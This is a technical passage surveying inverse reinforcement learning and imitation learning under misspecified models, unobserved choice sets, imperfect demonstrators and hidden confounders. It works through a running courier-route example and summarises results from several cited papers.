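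Shah and colleagues tried the second approach in 2019. Their method learns a planner from tasks in which the demonstrator's reward is known, then uses it to infer rewards in other tasks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that they found significant practical difficulties. In principle, the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone lacks. An observer who knows both the reward R and the resulting policy π knows what the planner p does with that reward, because p(R) = π.

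For example, the employer could hold test drives and pay the courier a bonus based only on speed. Route A is fastest, so if she still takes B, the observer might conclude that she avoids A out of habit and allow for this when interpreting her ordinary trips. This works only if her habits are the same in both settings and she cares only about the bonus during the test. If she takes B because she still wants to drive carefully, the observer will mistake one of her values for a bias.

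Another possible source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. These opposite reward functions lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might show which calculation she made. An observer would still have to know that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that chance and, if Alice were human, would have to find the corresponding process in her brain.

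## Proofs about imperfect choosers, wrong assumptions and few demonstrations

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't separate someone's values from their mistakes without a model of their behaviour. Observers therefore have to assume a model, and some part of it will be wrong. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans list three things an observer can misjudge about a person: the actions open to them, the information they have, and their long-term plans.

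If the observer doesn't know that a bridge was closed to the courier's van, her detour looks like a dislike of bridges. Even deciding what counts as an action can be difficult. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. An algorithm that treats the blow as a deliberate choice will use it to infer the pilot's values.

Missing information can make a failed plan look like a preference. Someone walks to a café, finds it closed and walks home. An observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude they wanted a walk. Similarly, a person who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects.

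Long-term plans are hard to infer because the reward may come long after the effort. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could do worse if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads there, so choosing the model that predicts best could mean choosing the wrong values. Internet companies also tend to have short recordings of many people, and their longer recordings cover only what people do online. They might show a student reading course notes for months but not the exam.

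Steinhardt and Evans simulate procrastination to show the effect of a wrong model. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task that takes 1 unit of effort, and she does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, because waiting slightly lowers the reward. After six days, an observer who assumed rational choices with random errors was very confident that the task was worth less to Alice than the effort. When she finished it, this observer's estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because the observer now attributed her whole record to random errors. A second observer, who allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that she didn't care about the task.

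### Which models tolerate errors

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied this problem in two papers. The earlier one, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defines robustness for a demonstrator who turns her true reward into a policy by some rule g, and an observer who sees the whole policy but assumes a different rule f. The observer looks for a reward that would produce the same policy under f. The rule f is robust to g if every reward the observer could find this way is close enough to the true reward. The definition also requires f to give good results when it is correct, and to be able to explain every policy g can produce.

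"Close enough" can mean that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, that it ranks all policies the same way.

| Assumed model | When the best policies are right despite an error | When the order of all policies is right despite an error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | When the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | When only β is wrong |
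| Causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | When only the weight on varied behaviour is wrong |

An observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal infers that every action she takes is one of the best and that every action she never takes is worse. If she chooses by any other rule, this inference is wrong for at least some reward functions.

The Boltzmann model is more robust. Suppose the courier takes B on 60% of days, A on 30% and C on 10%, which doesn't fit the Boltzmann formula for her true weights. An observer who assumes the formula will still correctly rank B first, but will wrongly rank A above C. If B closes, a planner using the inferred reward takes A, with a regret of 0.6. If habit leads the courier to take C on most days, the guarantee about the best route no longer holds.

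### A slightly wrong discount factor or transition model

Most behavioural models include a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities, and the observer usually has to estimate both. The earlier paper proved that if either is wrong, none of the three standard models guarantees the correct optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what the earlier paper presumed.

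To measure the size of an error, they use a distance between rewards called STARC. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with the smallest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the outcomes of an action.
2. Rescale both results to length 1, unless they are zero.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

Like the scale in the previous section, the distance runs from 0 (same order of policies) to 1 (opposite order). For the courier's three routes, the equal weights from the maximum-margin method are 0.31 from her true reward. The weights inferred from the ranking B, C, A are 0.06 away, and the negative of her true weights is 1 away. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an observer guessing at random would get a distance of roughly 0.5.

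A small distance between two rewards guarantees that optimising one causes low regret under the other, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, the regret could be high, though it need not be.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities differ at all from the real ones, the inferred reward can be at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true reward. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next.

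Suppose the courier can drive straight to the hospital and earn 1, or first stop at a pharmacy for a second parcel, which earns nothing at the pharmacy and 2 at the hospital. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An observer who assumes her discount factor is 0.91 could explain her choices with a reward of −180.2 for reaching the pharmacy and 200 for driving on from there, since −180.2 + 0.91 × 200 = 1.8. With the correct discount factor, these rewards make the detour worth −0.2, so a planner using them would drive straight to the hospital.

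If the planner also used 0.91, the two errors would cancel and the planner would make the detour, as she does. But it can choose wrongly when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the reward in a different town.

Skalse and Abate illustrate a wrong assumption about transition probabilities with a robot on a slippery floor. When the robot tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose its true reward is −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right gives an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so the robot prefers it. An observer who assumes the floor isn't slippery will conclude that the robot gets a positive reward for moving straight right, although the true reward is −1.

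These examples need unusual rewards. In the pharmacy example, the observer's error in comparing the two routes is 0.01 times the inferred reward for the second leg, so the planner goes wrong only if that reward is above 80. A method that prefers small rewards would avoid this mistake. Like the results about new environments, these theorems describe worst cases. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail, even if the model works for most other pairs, so the theorems don't show how often large errors happen.

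Restricting the possible rewards can again help. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which only one kind of move is rewarded. Assuming the wrong discount factor then causes no errors in the inferred best policies, but only because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

### Options the demonstrator didn't have

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study what happens when a robot is wrong about the choice set, the options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only packet they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

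The same mistake can reverse what an observer infers about the courier. Suppose a fourth route, H, has scores of 2.5 for speed and 4 for care. Under her true weights it would earn 4.7, more than any other route, but roadworks have blocked it. She takes B, and the observer, who hasn't heard about the roadworks, assumes that she rejected H. For B to be at least as good as the alternatives,

For B to rank at least as high as H, we need 0.5w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, so speed must count at least twice as much as care. For B to rank at least as high as A, we need −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0, so speed must count at most twice as much.

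The only non-zero weights that satisfy both and put B above C favour speed by 2 to 1, but her true weights favour care by 4 to 3. Under the inferred weights, A, B and H tie, so a planner might choose A and lose 1.0.

Allowing for random errors doesn't solve the problem. If the courier follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and the observer has unlimited records, the best-fitting weights are about (−0.38, −0.32). The observer concludes that she dislikes both speed and care, because that best explains why she never takes a route that is good on both. But the fitted model also predicts that she will take H on 19% of trips. After a few dozen trips without H, an observer who checked this prediction would have good reason to suspect that H was unavailable.

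Freedman and colleagues sorted these mistakes into five types and tested them in four simulated grids containing lava. For each type in each grid, they generated six random pairs of choice sets, each pairing the simulated person's actual set with the set the robot assumed. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the correct choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Who had the best option | The robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
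|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Too small | 0.04 |
| Person and robot | Too large | −0.04 |
| Person and robot | Missing some real options and including false ones | −0.001 |
| Robot's assumed set only | Too large | 0.23 |
| Robot's assumed set only | Missing some real options and including false ones | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7. In these cases, the person's choice could be the worst option in the robot's assumed set, which would lead the robot to conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they really want.

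The matching figures of 0.04 and −0.04 follow from a theorem. If the person would choose the same option from either of two sets, and mistaking the first set for the second is as likely as the reverse, the two mistakes produce equal and opposite regrets, which average to zero. Real mistakes are unlikely to be this balanced, because a person with a blind spot will overlook the same kind of option repeatedly. Freedman and colleagues also say that their random choice sets aren't realistic.

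They therefore tried one plausible bias. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered one that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. This extra path led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming a large choice set may be safer for a robot, because this makes the worst type of mistake less likely. But the assumed set was too large in both the lava-avoiding path and the courier's route H examples. The advice is safest when the person's real best option was available to them.

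### Declaring how imperfect each demonstrator is

Instead of specifying how people make mistakes, an observer could specify only how large their mistakes are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, develop this approach for several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a bound εₖ on how far their policy falls short of the best one. A reward r stays in the feasible set only if, for every k,

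(return of the best policy under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ εₖ.

Although the best policy depends on r, this condition can be made linear by adding an unknown value v for each state, as in Ng and Russell's program. Each state's v must be at least the reward for any action plus the discounted value of what follows. The average v over the starting states is then at least the return of the best policy, and requiring it to exceed the demonstrator's return by no more than εₖ gives a linear constraint. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy this constraint for every demonstrator.

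The bounds are meaningful only if rewards have a fixed scale, so Kim and colleagues require all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. They also scale a policy's return to be its average reward, weighted by the share of discounted time it spends on each action in each state. On this scale, the courier's routes A, B and C have rewards of 0.286, 0.375 and 0.339. If she takes B on four days out of five and C on the fifth, her return falls short of the best by 0.2 × (0.375 − 0.339), or about 0.007.

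Suppose the observer declares a bound of 0.01. If C is the best route, it can be better than B by at most 0.0125, because she loses that advantage on the 80% of days when she takes B. The same limit applies to A. The observer therefore learns that B is either the best route or very close to it, without assuming anything about why she sometimes takes C.

### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a constraint never enlarges the feasible set. It shrinks the set exactly when the set contains a reward under which the new demonstrator falls short by more than their declared bound.

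Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Consider a reward that gives the same positive value to every action earlier demonstrators took and zero to all others. Those demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, so their bounds can't rule it out. Suppose a new demonstrator spends a share α of their time on actions that nobody has taken before, and earlier demonstrators took n different actions (counting the same action in two states as two). The new demonstrator then falls short of optimal by α/n under this reward, so a declared bound below α/n eliminates the reward.

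This condition is easy to satisfy for a single decision with few options. If one courier has always taken C, and a second takes B on four days out of five, any bound below 0.8 works for the second courier. But in a large environment, n can be in the hundreds and the bound has to be tiny. Kim and colleagues attribute this small size to their reward scale, which makes each reward small.

### Two theorems about recovering the reward

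A smaller feasible set is useful only if the remaining rewards support good decisions. Kim and colleagues measure the set's quality by the furthest the truly optimal policy could fall short of the best policy under any reward in the set. If this gap is zero, the truly optimal policy is also optimal under every remaining reward. Both of their theorems assume that the declared bounds are wide enough to include the rewards to be recovered.

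According to the first theorem, the gap is at most

(difference in behaviour from the optimal policy) + (declared bound),

for any demonstrator or weighted mixture of demonstrators. The difference in behaviour is the sum of the differences in time spent on each action. The courier takes B 20% too rarely and C 20% too often, a difference of 0.4, so with a bound of 0.01 the theorem limits the gap to 0.41. The real gap is 0.0125. The theorem is therefore correct but very cautious, and it guarantees a small gap only if someone, or some mixture of people, behaves almost optimally.

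The second theorem is meant to cover cases where nobody does. Take any reward r that should be ruled out because the truly optimal policy falls short by more than δ under it. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a comparison reward r′ that meet three conditions:

- The truly optimal policy is optimal under r′.
- Under r′, demonstrator k falls short by an amount between εₖ − δ and εₖ.
- The optimal policy's lead over k is larger under r than under r′.

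Under r, the demonstrator then falls short of the optimal policy by more than εₖ − δ, and the optimal policy falls short of the best by more than δ. The demonstrator therefore falls short of the best by more than εₖ, which violates the demonstrator's bound and eliminates r. If every such r can be eliminated this way, the gap is at most δ.

These conditions are much harder to meet than they look. No one can outscore the optimal policy under r′, so the last condition requires that policy to score strictly higher than demonstrator k under r. But if r rewards only an action that the optimal policy never takes, the optimal policy gets zero reward and can't outscore anyone. The theorem therefore applies only if δ is at least as large as the share of time that some policy could spend on such an action. In a single choice between routes, a policy can take a bad route every time, so δ must be at least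 1. No policy can fall short by more than 1 on this scale, so the theorem's guarantee is trivial.

Combining demonstrators who know different things doesn't necessarily rule out a wrong reward either. Suppose a town has two districts with equal traffic, each with a shortcut worth 0.5 and a main road worth nothing. One courier knows only the first shortcut and another knows only the second. The best return is 0.5 and each courier earns 0.25, so 0.25 is an accurate bound on how far each falls short. Under the opposite reward, where the main roads are worth 0.5 and the shortcuts nothing, each courier still earns 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. Together the couriers demonstrate every part of the best policy, but their bounds can't rule out this second reward, which is wrong about both districts.

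### Comparison with maximum-entropy and ranking methods

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can stay badly wrong on data for which the paper's first theorem guarantees an almost perfect result. Their examples involve a single decision.

In the maximum-entropy example, one good demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions, and many bad ones always take the worse. Each bad demonstrator has a declared bound of 1, which allows any behaviour, so the bad demonstrators don't affect the feasible-set method. The maximum-entropy method gives each demonstrator a reliability β, set in this version from the declared bounds, and then fits one reward to everyone's choices. If β is above zero for the bad demonstrators, enough of them will make the fitted reward favour the worse action. With β = 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for each bad one, 95 bad demonstrators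 are enough for the fitted reward to rate the worse action at least 0.5 higher.

The ranking example has three actions. A good demonstrator always takes the best one, two middling demonstrators nearly always take the second-best, and a bad demonstrator takes the worst. The learner receives three comparisons, which rank the good demonstrator and each middling one above the bad one. Since two of the three favour the second-best action, the fitted reward function gives reward only for that action.

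The example leaves out the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the middling ones. If the learner also has those, rewarding only the best action minimizes the logistic loss, and the error disappears. T-REX would normally use these pairs, because it compares demonstrations of different rank. The example shows that the choice of comparisons matters, but it doesn't show a problem with complete rankings.

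### The grid and language-model experiments

Even a small feasible set can contain many rewards, including one that assigns the same value to everything. Kim and colleagues choose the reward for which the demonstrators' average return most exceeds that of a deliberately poor baseline policy.

The first tests of the method used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts to other squares. The demonstrators headed for a goal and ignored any portals they didn't know about. In one set of tests, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table gives the average amount by which the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward, over 20 random maps.

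| Demonstrators | Feasible set, with 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, with 20 | Maximum entropy, with 1 | Maximum entropy, with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Kim and colleagues say that their second theorem predicts the improvement when each demonstrator knows one portal, but the theorem can't guarantee a gap below about 0.6, so it doesn't explain a result of 0.043. This is because a policy in this grid can walk to a central square with no portal and keep using the portal action, which leaves it in place. It can spend about 60% of its discounted time doing this, and the optimal policy never does it. The theorems also concern the worst reward in the set, whereas in the experiment they measured only the selected one.

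The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a series of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With their method, the rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing, because it learned to favour the "unknown" calls that filled most of the demonstrations.

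The feasible-set method had an advantage in this comparison because its baseline was an answer in which every tool call was "unknown". With five demonstrators, a correct call appears in a fifth of the demonstrations and never in the baseline, so the rule for selecting a reward favours correct calls even without the bounds. Kim and colleagues tested only bounds of 0.1 in both experiments, so the results don't show how much the bounds contributed.

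### What happens when the bounds are wrong

A bound is an upper limit on the return a demonstrator loses under the true reward, which the observer is trying to find. An observer may have a rough idea of someone's skill, but turning "quite a good driver" into 0.01 or 0.1 requires knowing how much return depends on each choice.

A bound of 0.1 would be useless for the courier, because the best and worst routes differ by only 0.089 and even someone who took the worst route every day would satisfy it. A bound that is too small does more harm. If the observer sets it to zero for the courier who occasionally takes C, the only rewards left are those under which B and C tie for best, and her true reward is not among them. If the observer also sets a bound of zero for a courier who always takes A, only the flat reward is left.

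Every policy is optimal under the flat reward, so that reward satisfies any bounds the observer assumes. The feasible set is therefore never empty, and the observer gets no warning even when the bounds are badly wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a linear constraint when the observer also knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least some positive amount. This constraint rules out the flat reward, so contradictory assumptions can leave the feasible set empty, and the observer can then tell that something is wrong.

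When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with large ones and gradually reducing them while monitoring performance on validation data. They acknowledge that better ways of choosing bounds are needed. Monitoring performance also requires independent evidence of what good performance is, such as a known reward or human judgments. If the only evidence is how well the reward predicts behaviour, the observer faces the same problem as with the person who seems to enjoy 99 days of boring work.

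### Few demonstrations

Most of these proofs assume that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. With few recordings, the observed action frequencies will differ from the true ones by chance. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, can guarantee a small STARC distance when the observed policy is even slightly wrong.

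People with weak preferences behave almost like people with equally weak but opposite preferences. Suppose a courier has weights of (0.06, 0.08), a tenth of the usual ones, and β = 1. She takes B on 34.9% of days. With weights of (−0.06, −0.08), she would take it on 31.8%. Over 100 trips, chance typically shifts the observed share by about five percentage points, so an observer could easily infer the reverse of her true preferences. With the usual weights, the two shares would be 49% and 19%, and 100 trips would almost certainly be enough to distinguish them.

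Setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't restore the guarantee, because adding a large constant to every route's reward wouldn't change her choices. The finding is less alarming in terms of regret, though. STARC penalizes reversing a weak preference as much as reversing a strong one, but with weights this small, her regret is only 0.1 even on the worst route.

Sparse data cause a different problem when an algorithm optimises the reward it has learned. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, ICML 2025) shows that if the data cover every action in every state, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees a policy with low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions for which regret can still be high.

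Suppose 98% of an observer's records are of route B, with 1% each for A and C. A learned reward is correct for B and C but gives A 5.2 instead of 3.2. Its average error over the data is only 0.02, yet a planner using it takes A every day and loses 1.0 each time. Optimisation changes which errors matter because the planner chooses the route with the highest predicted reward, which favours routes that the learned reward overrates.

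In this example, overrating C by 0.4 makes it tie with B, and C makes up 1% of the data, so the average error must be below 0.004 to guarantee that the planner takes B. If C made up only 0.1% of the data, the limit would be 0.0004. The required accuracy therefore depends on how rare the neglected options are and how bad they are.

More generally, high regret is possible whenever a bad policy can stay within states and actions that make up a very small part of the data, because a learned reward can overrate all of them with little effect on its average error. This can be hard to avoid in a large environment. If 100 bad routes share no streets, at least one of them must account for 1% or less of the data, however it is collected.

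Developers often penalise a policy for moving too far from the behaviour in the data, especially when they train language models on human feedback. Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems can remain despite these penalties. A penalty makes rare options less attractive, but a large enough overestimate of their reward can outweigh it.

Competent demonstrators produce this kind of data because they rarely choose bad options. Assuming that the reward depends on a few features can help, since errors on different routes are then linked. If speed and care are the only features, a reward that gives B and C their correct returns must also give A its correct return. A reward that is correct only for B can still be wrong for A. For example, weights of (1.4, 0) give B its correct return of 4.2 but give A 5.6, so a planner using them would take A, the courier's worst route.

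## Causal analysis of choices with unrecorded causes

More recordings can make up for sparse data and average out random mistakes, but they don't help when every recording leaves out something the demonstrator was reacting to.

Suppose on some afternoons a school on route B lets out just as the courier sets off. B's real care score falls from 3 to 1, so under her weights of (0.6, 0.8) its return falls from 4.2 to 2.6. C's return is still 3.8, so she takes C. The log omits the school and lists B's usual scores of (3, 3).

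An observer who assumes that she is optimal sees her choose (1, 4) over (3, 3), which requires

w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 3w₁ + 3w₂, or w₂ ≥ 2w₁.

The observer concludes that care counts at least twice as much as speed, but the true ratio is 4 to 3. Observing a hundred more such afternoons would not correct the error, because each would produce the same inequality.

The school is a confounder, an unrecorded cause that affects both the choice and its outcome. In a causal diagram, each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

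```
        School lets out (not recorded)
          |                      |
          v                      v
   Choice of route  ------>  Care on the trip
```

This mistake differs from the one about route H, which roadworks had closed. Route B is open on school days, but it is worth less than one would infer from the log.

### Noise, spurious features and confounders

With enough trips, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovers the weights of a courier who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, despite her mistakes. If the school lets out on one day in five, her trips approach 20% on A, 43% on B and 37% on C, and the same calculation gives weights of about (0.34, 0.54). Care now appears to count 1.6 times as much as speed, and more trips only make the observer more certain of this. A planner using these weights to choose between C and a new route with scores (4, 2) takes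 C. Her true weights give the new route a value of 4.0 and C a value of 3.8, so the planner's regret is 0.2.

An unrecorded cause that affects only the choice is not a confounder. If the courier sometimes misreads a street sign and ends up on C, the mistake changes her route but not any route's score, so it has the same effect as random noise.

Unlike a confounder, a spurious feature is recorded in the log. Suppose the log also counts trees, and the safer streets happen to have more of them. An observer might conclude that the courier likes trees, but trips along safe streets without trees would correct this mistake, and experimenters can arrange such trips. Logging more routes would still leave the school unrecorded.

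Confounding can also make a good decision look like a mistake. If the school lets out on one day in five, an optimal courier takes B on four days and C on the fifth. Her log is identical to that of the courier who takes C on the fifth day by mistake. Taking B every day would raise the average return from 4.12 to 4.2 if the trips along C were mistakes, but lower it to 3.88 if they were made because of the school.

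### The highway example

Researchers who study causal inference use a similar example about drivers filmed by drones. The footage shows where the cars are, but not their tail lights. A driver sees from the tail lights that the car in front is braking and responds, but an imitator working from the footage can't see those lights.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) models a driver following another car with three binary variables. U is 1 when the front car brakes, which it does half the time. X is 1 when the driver behind accelerates. Y is 1 when the distance between the cars is right, which happens when exactly one of U and X is 1. The reward is αY, where α is an unknown positive number. The driver accelerates exactly when the front car isn't braking, so Y is always 1 and the reward is always α.

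The driver accelerates half the time, so a policy learned by behaviour cloning accelerates at random half the time. It gets the distance right half the time, and its reward is 0.5α.

For inverse reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues use Syed and Schapire's game, in which an opponent chooses the weights. The learner has to predict what each policy would earn. In the footage, the distance was always right, whether or not the driver accelerated, so a standard learner predicts that every policy earns α and is as good as the driver's. But a policy that always accelerates actually earns 0.5α.

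In a contrasting version, the hidden cause is the driver's own operating error. This error affects whether the driver accelerates, which happens 90% of the time, but the distance depends only on the driver's action.

| Hidden cause | Demonstrator earns | Cloning earns | Inverse reinforcement learning predicts | Inverse reinforcement learning earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects the action only | 0.9α | 0.9α | α | α |
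| Affects the action and the distance | α | 0.5α | α | 0.5α |

Inverse reinforcement learning removes the driver's errors and does better than the driver when the hidden cause is only noise. But it loses half the reward if the hidden cause is a confounder, even though it predicts no loss.

The learner has the right reward, with α positive, but the wrong estimate of what accelerating causes. The distance was right whenever the driver chose to accelerate, but it might not be right if someone accelerated regardless of the tail light. The front car brakes half the time in this example, so no policy that ignores the tail light could earn more than 0.5α. If the front car braked only 20% of the time, always accelerating would earn 0.8α, cloning 0.68α and never accelerating 0.2α. The standard learner would still predict α for all three, so it could pick the worst.

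### When an imitator can still match the demonstrator

Whether imitation can work depends on what causes what, and a causal diagram states assumptions about this. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, prove a condition for imitability in the case of a single decision whose outcome nobody records. They call the demonstrator's performance imitable if a policy computed from the recordings would match the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes in every environment that fits the diagram.

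Their condition concerns backdoor paths, which connect the action to the outcome, following arrows in either direction, and begin with an arrow pointing into the action. In the courier's diagram, the path runs from her choice back to the school and then forward to the care on the trip. The performance is imitable if and only if the imitator can observe a set of recorded variables Z that blocks every such path. The imitator should then copy how often the demonstrator takes each action for each value of Z.

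No recorded variable blocks the path through the school. If the observer adds the school's timetable to the log, an imitator can copy the courier's choices separately for school days and other days, and it earns 4.12, the same as she does. The drone footage already includes speeds and positions, but they don't block the path through the tail light. In a version of the highway example that includes them, Zhang and colleagues find that a clone using them still earns 0.5, while the driver earns 1.

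Using every recorded variable isn't always safe either. In another simulation, the tail light affects the outcome only through the driver's action, and the footage shows a car on the left braking. That car responds both to the tail light and to the weather, which also affects the outcome. An imitator that uses the left car makes its own action depend on the weather, although the driver's didn't. The distance between its distribution of outcomes and the driver's was 0.29. For an imitator that ignored the left car, the distance was 0.002.

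When the condition fails, no policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator in every environment that fits the diagram, but some policy may do so in a particular one. Bareinboim and colleagues extend the condition to sequences of actions, where a later action can sometimes repair an earlier error. They generated 10,000 random environments for each of four diagrams. In the diagram that fails the condition, cloning missed the demonstrator's performance by only 0.19% on average, so the 50% loss in the highway example is far from typical of that simulation. This small average gap doesn't show that confounding is harmless, because randomly generated demonstrators may not react to hidden causes as closely as real drivers do.

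An imitator can also use recorded data to match an outcome that nobody recorded. Suppose a courier's choice affects the outcome only through how often her van brakes hard, and the log records this. If the imitator can work out how often the van would brake hard under each policy, they can choose a policy that reproduces the frequency in her log, and the outcome will then match hers. Zhang and colleagues call a variable used this way, such as hard braking here, an imitation surrogate.

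Each policy's effect on the surrogate is hard to work out because the school may also affect braking. One solution is to record an intermediate step, between the choice and the braking, that the school doesn't affect directly. In a test with this structure, where the intermediate step was an image of a digit, the surrogate method came within 0.06 of the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes, compared with 0.19 for cloning.

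### What inverse reinforcement learning needs

Inverse reinforcement learning has to predict the outcomes of policies the demonstrator never followed, whereas cloning only has to reproduce what the demonstrator did. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the learner can make these predictions if it finds a set of inputs that meets the backdoor condition and then drops every input not needed to meet it. The learner can then compute the outcomes of any policy that uses the remaining inputs and use those predictions to play Syed and Schapire's game.

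One simulation used five outcome features and also gave the learner the constraint that the reward never falls as two of them increase. The causal version of inverse reinforcement learning outperformed the demonstrator, while the standard version fell short of it. As in Syed and Schapire's driving simulation, the improvement over the demonstrator came from prior knowledge about the reward.

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that when the reward function is unknown, no causal diagram lets the learner calculate a policy's expected reward from the recordings. With a suitable diagram, the learner can predict how much speed and care a policy will produce, but it still needs a behavioural model to infer each one's weight in the reward.

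The diagram is an assumption too. An observer who leaves the school out of it will find no backdoor path and conclude that imitation is safe. The observer can't detect the omission from the courier's log, because the log looks the same as that of someone who takes C by mistake.

### Causes that the demonstrator can't see either

So far, the demonstrator has known about the hidden cause. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, also consider causes hidden from both the demonstrator and the imitator. Their example is an airline's ticket prices. The managers know about holidays and local events that the dataset leaves out. Operating costs, which the managers don't know when they set their profit margin, also change the final price:

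recorded price = price the managers intended + effect of unexpected costs.

The two hidden causes need different remedies. An imitator can partly infer the holidays from earlier prices and sales. But high costs can last for several days, raising both yesterday's price and today's. A clone that uses recent prices will learn to follow high prices with more high prices, as if that were a deliberate policy.

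Shao and colleagues separate the two using an instrumental variable, a standard tool in econometrics. The instrument here is the record up to k steps ago, where k is long enough for the old costs to have stopped mattering. It must meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the current unexpected costs.
- It helps to predict the more recent record.
- It affects today's price only through the more recent record and the hidden causes.

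Suppose we average today's recorded price over all occasions with the same old record. The unexpected costs average to zero, which leaves

average recorded price = average price under the imitator's policy.

The imitator looks for a policy that satisfies this equation for every old record. In practice, the algorithm first learns to simulate the recent record from the old one, then trains the policy on the simulated records. Training on the real recent records would reintroduce the lasting costs.

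This works only if the unexpected costs are added to the intended price and someone knows k or an upper limit on it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that k generally can't be verified from data, though statistical tests can provide indirect evidence. They also say the method doesn't suit every setting, particularly healthcare, where hidden causes often don't simply add to the action. Without such assumptions, an observer generally can't identify the demonstrator's policy and can at best put limits on the effects of actions.

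Even with them, the imitator may fall short. Over T steps, the loss compared with the demonstrator is at most

T²(cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the error in satisfying the equation, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c measures how sensitive the noise distribution is to small shifts. δ is an upper limit on how much of the demonstrator's private information cannot be recovered from the record. More data can reduce ε but not δ. The bound on the loss is also very loose for long tasks. With 500 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, it is below the largest possible loss only if δ is less than 0.001.

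The method did much better in simulations than this suggests. Shao and colleagues trained it on 40 trajectories of 500 steps each, in the ticket-pricing task and three simulated robot tasks, and it scored higher than the other imitation methods. In the pricing task, ordinary cloning scored close to a random policy, even with the whole record. As k rose to 20, the instrument weakened and the new method lost most of its advantage over an earlier one that handled only the unexpected costs. All these methods learn a policy, so even perfect imitation wouldn't show what the managers value.

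### How much missing information would explain poor choices

An observer who can't find the hidden cause can still ask how large it would have to be to explain the choices. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) illustrates this with doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a standard method may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. But the data are also consistent with every decision being right and one measurement being missing.

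Benac and colleagues assume that the decisions were close to optimal and look for the smallest amount of missing information that would make them appear so. For each trajectory n, they add an adjustment zₙ and solve

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to (total mismatch between recorded and optimal actions) ≤ ζ.

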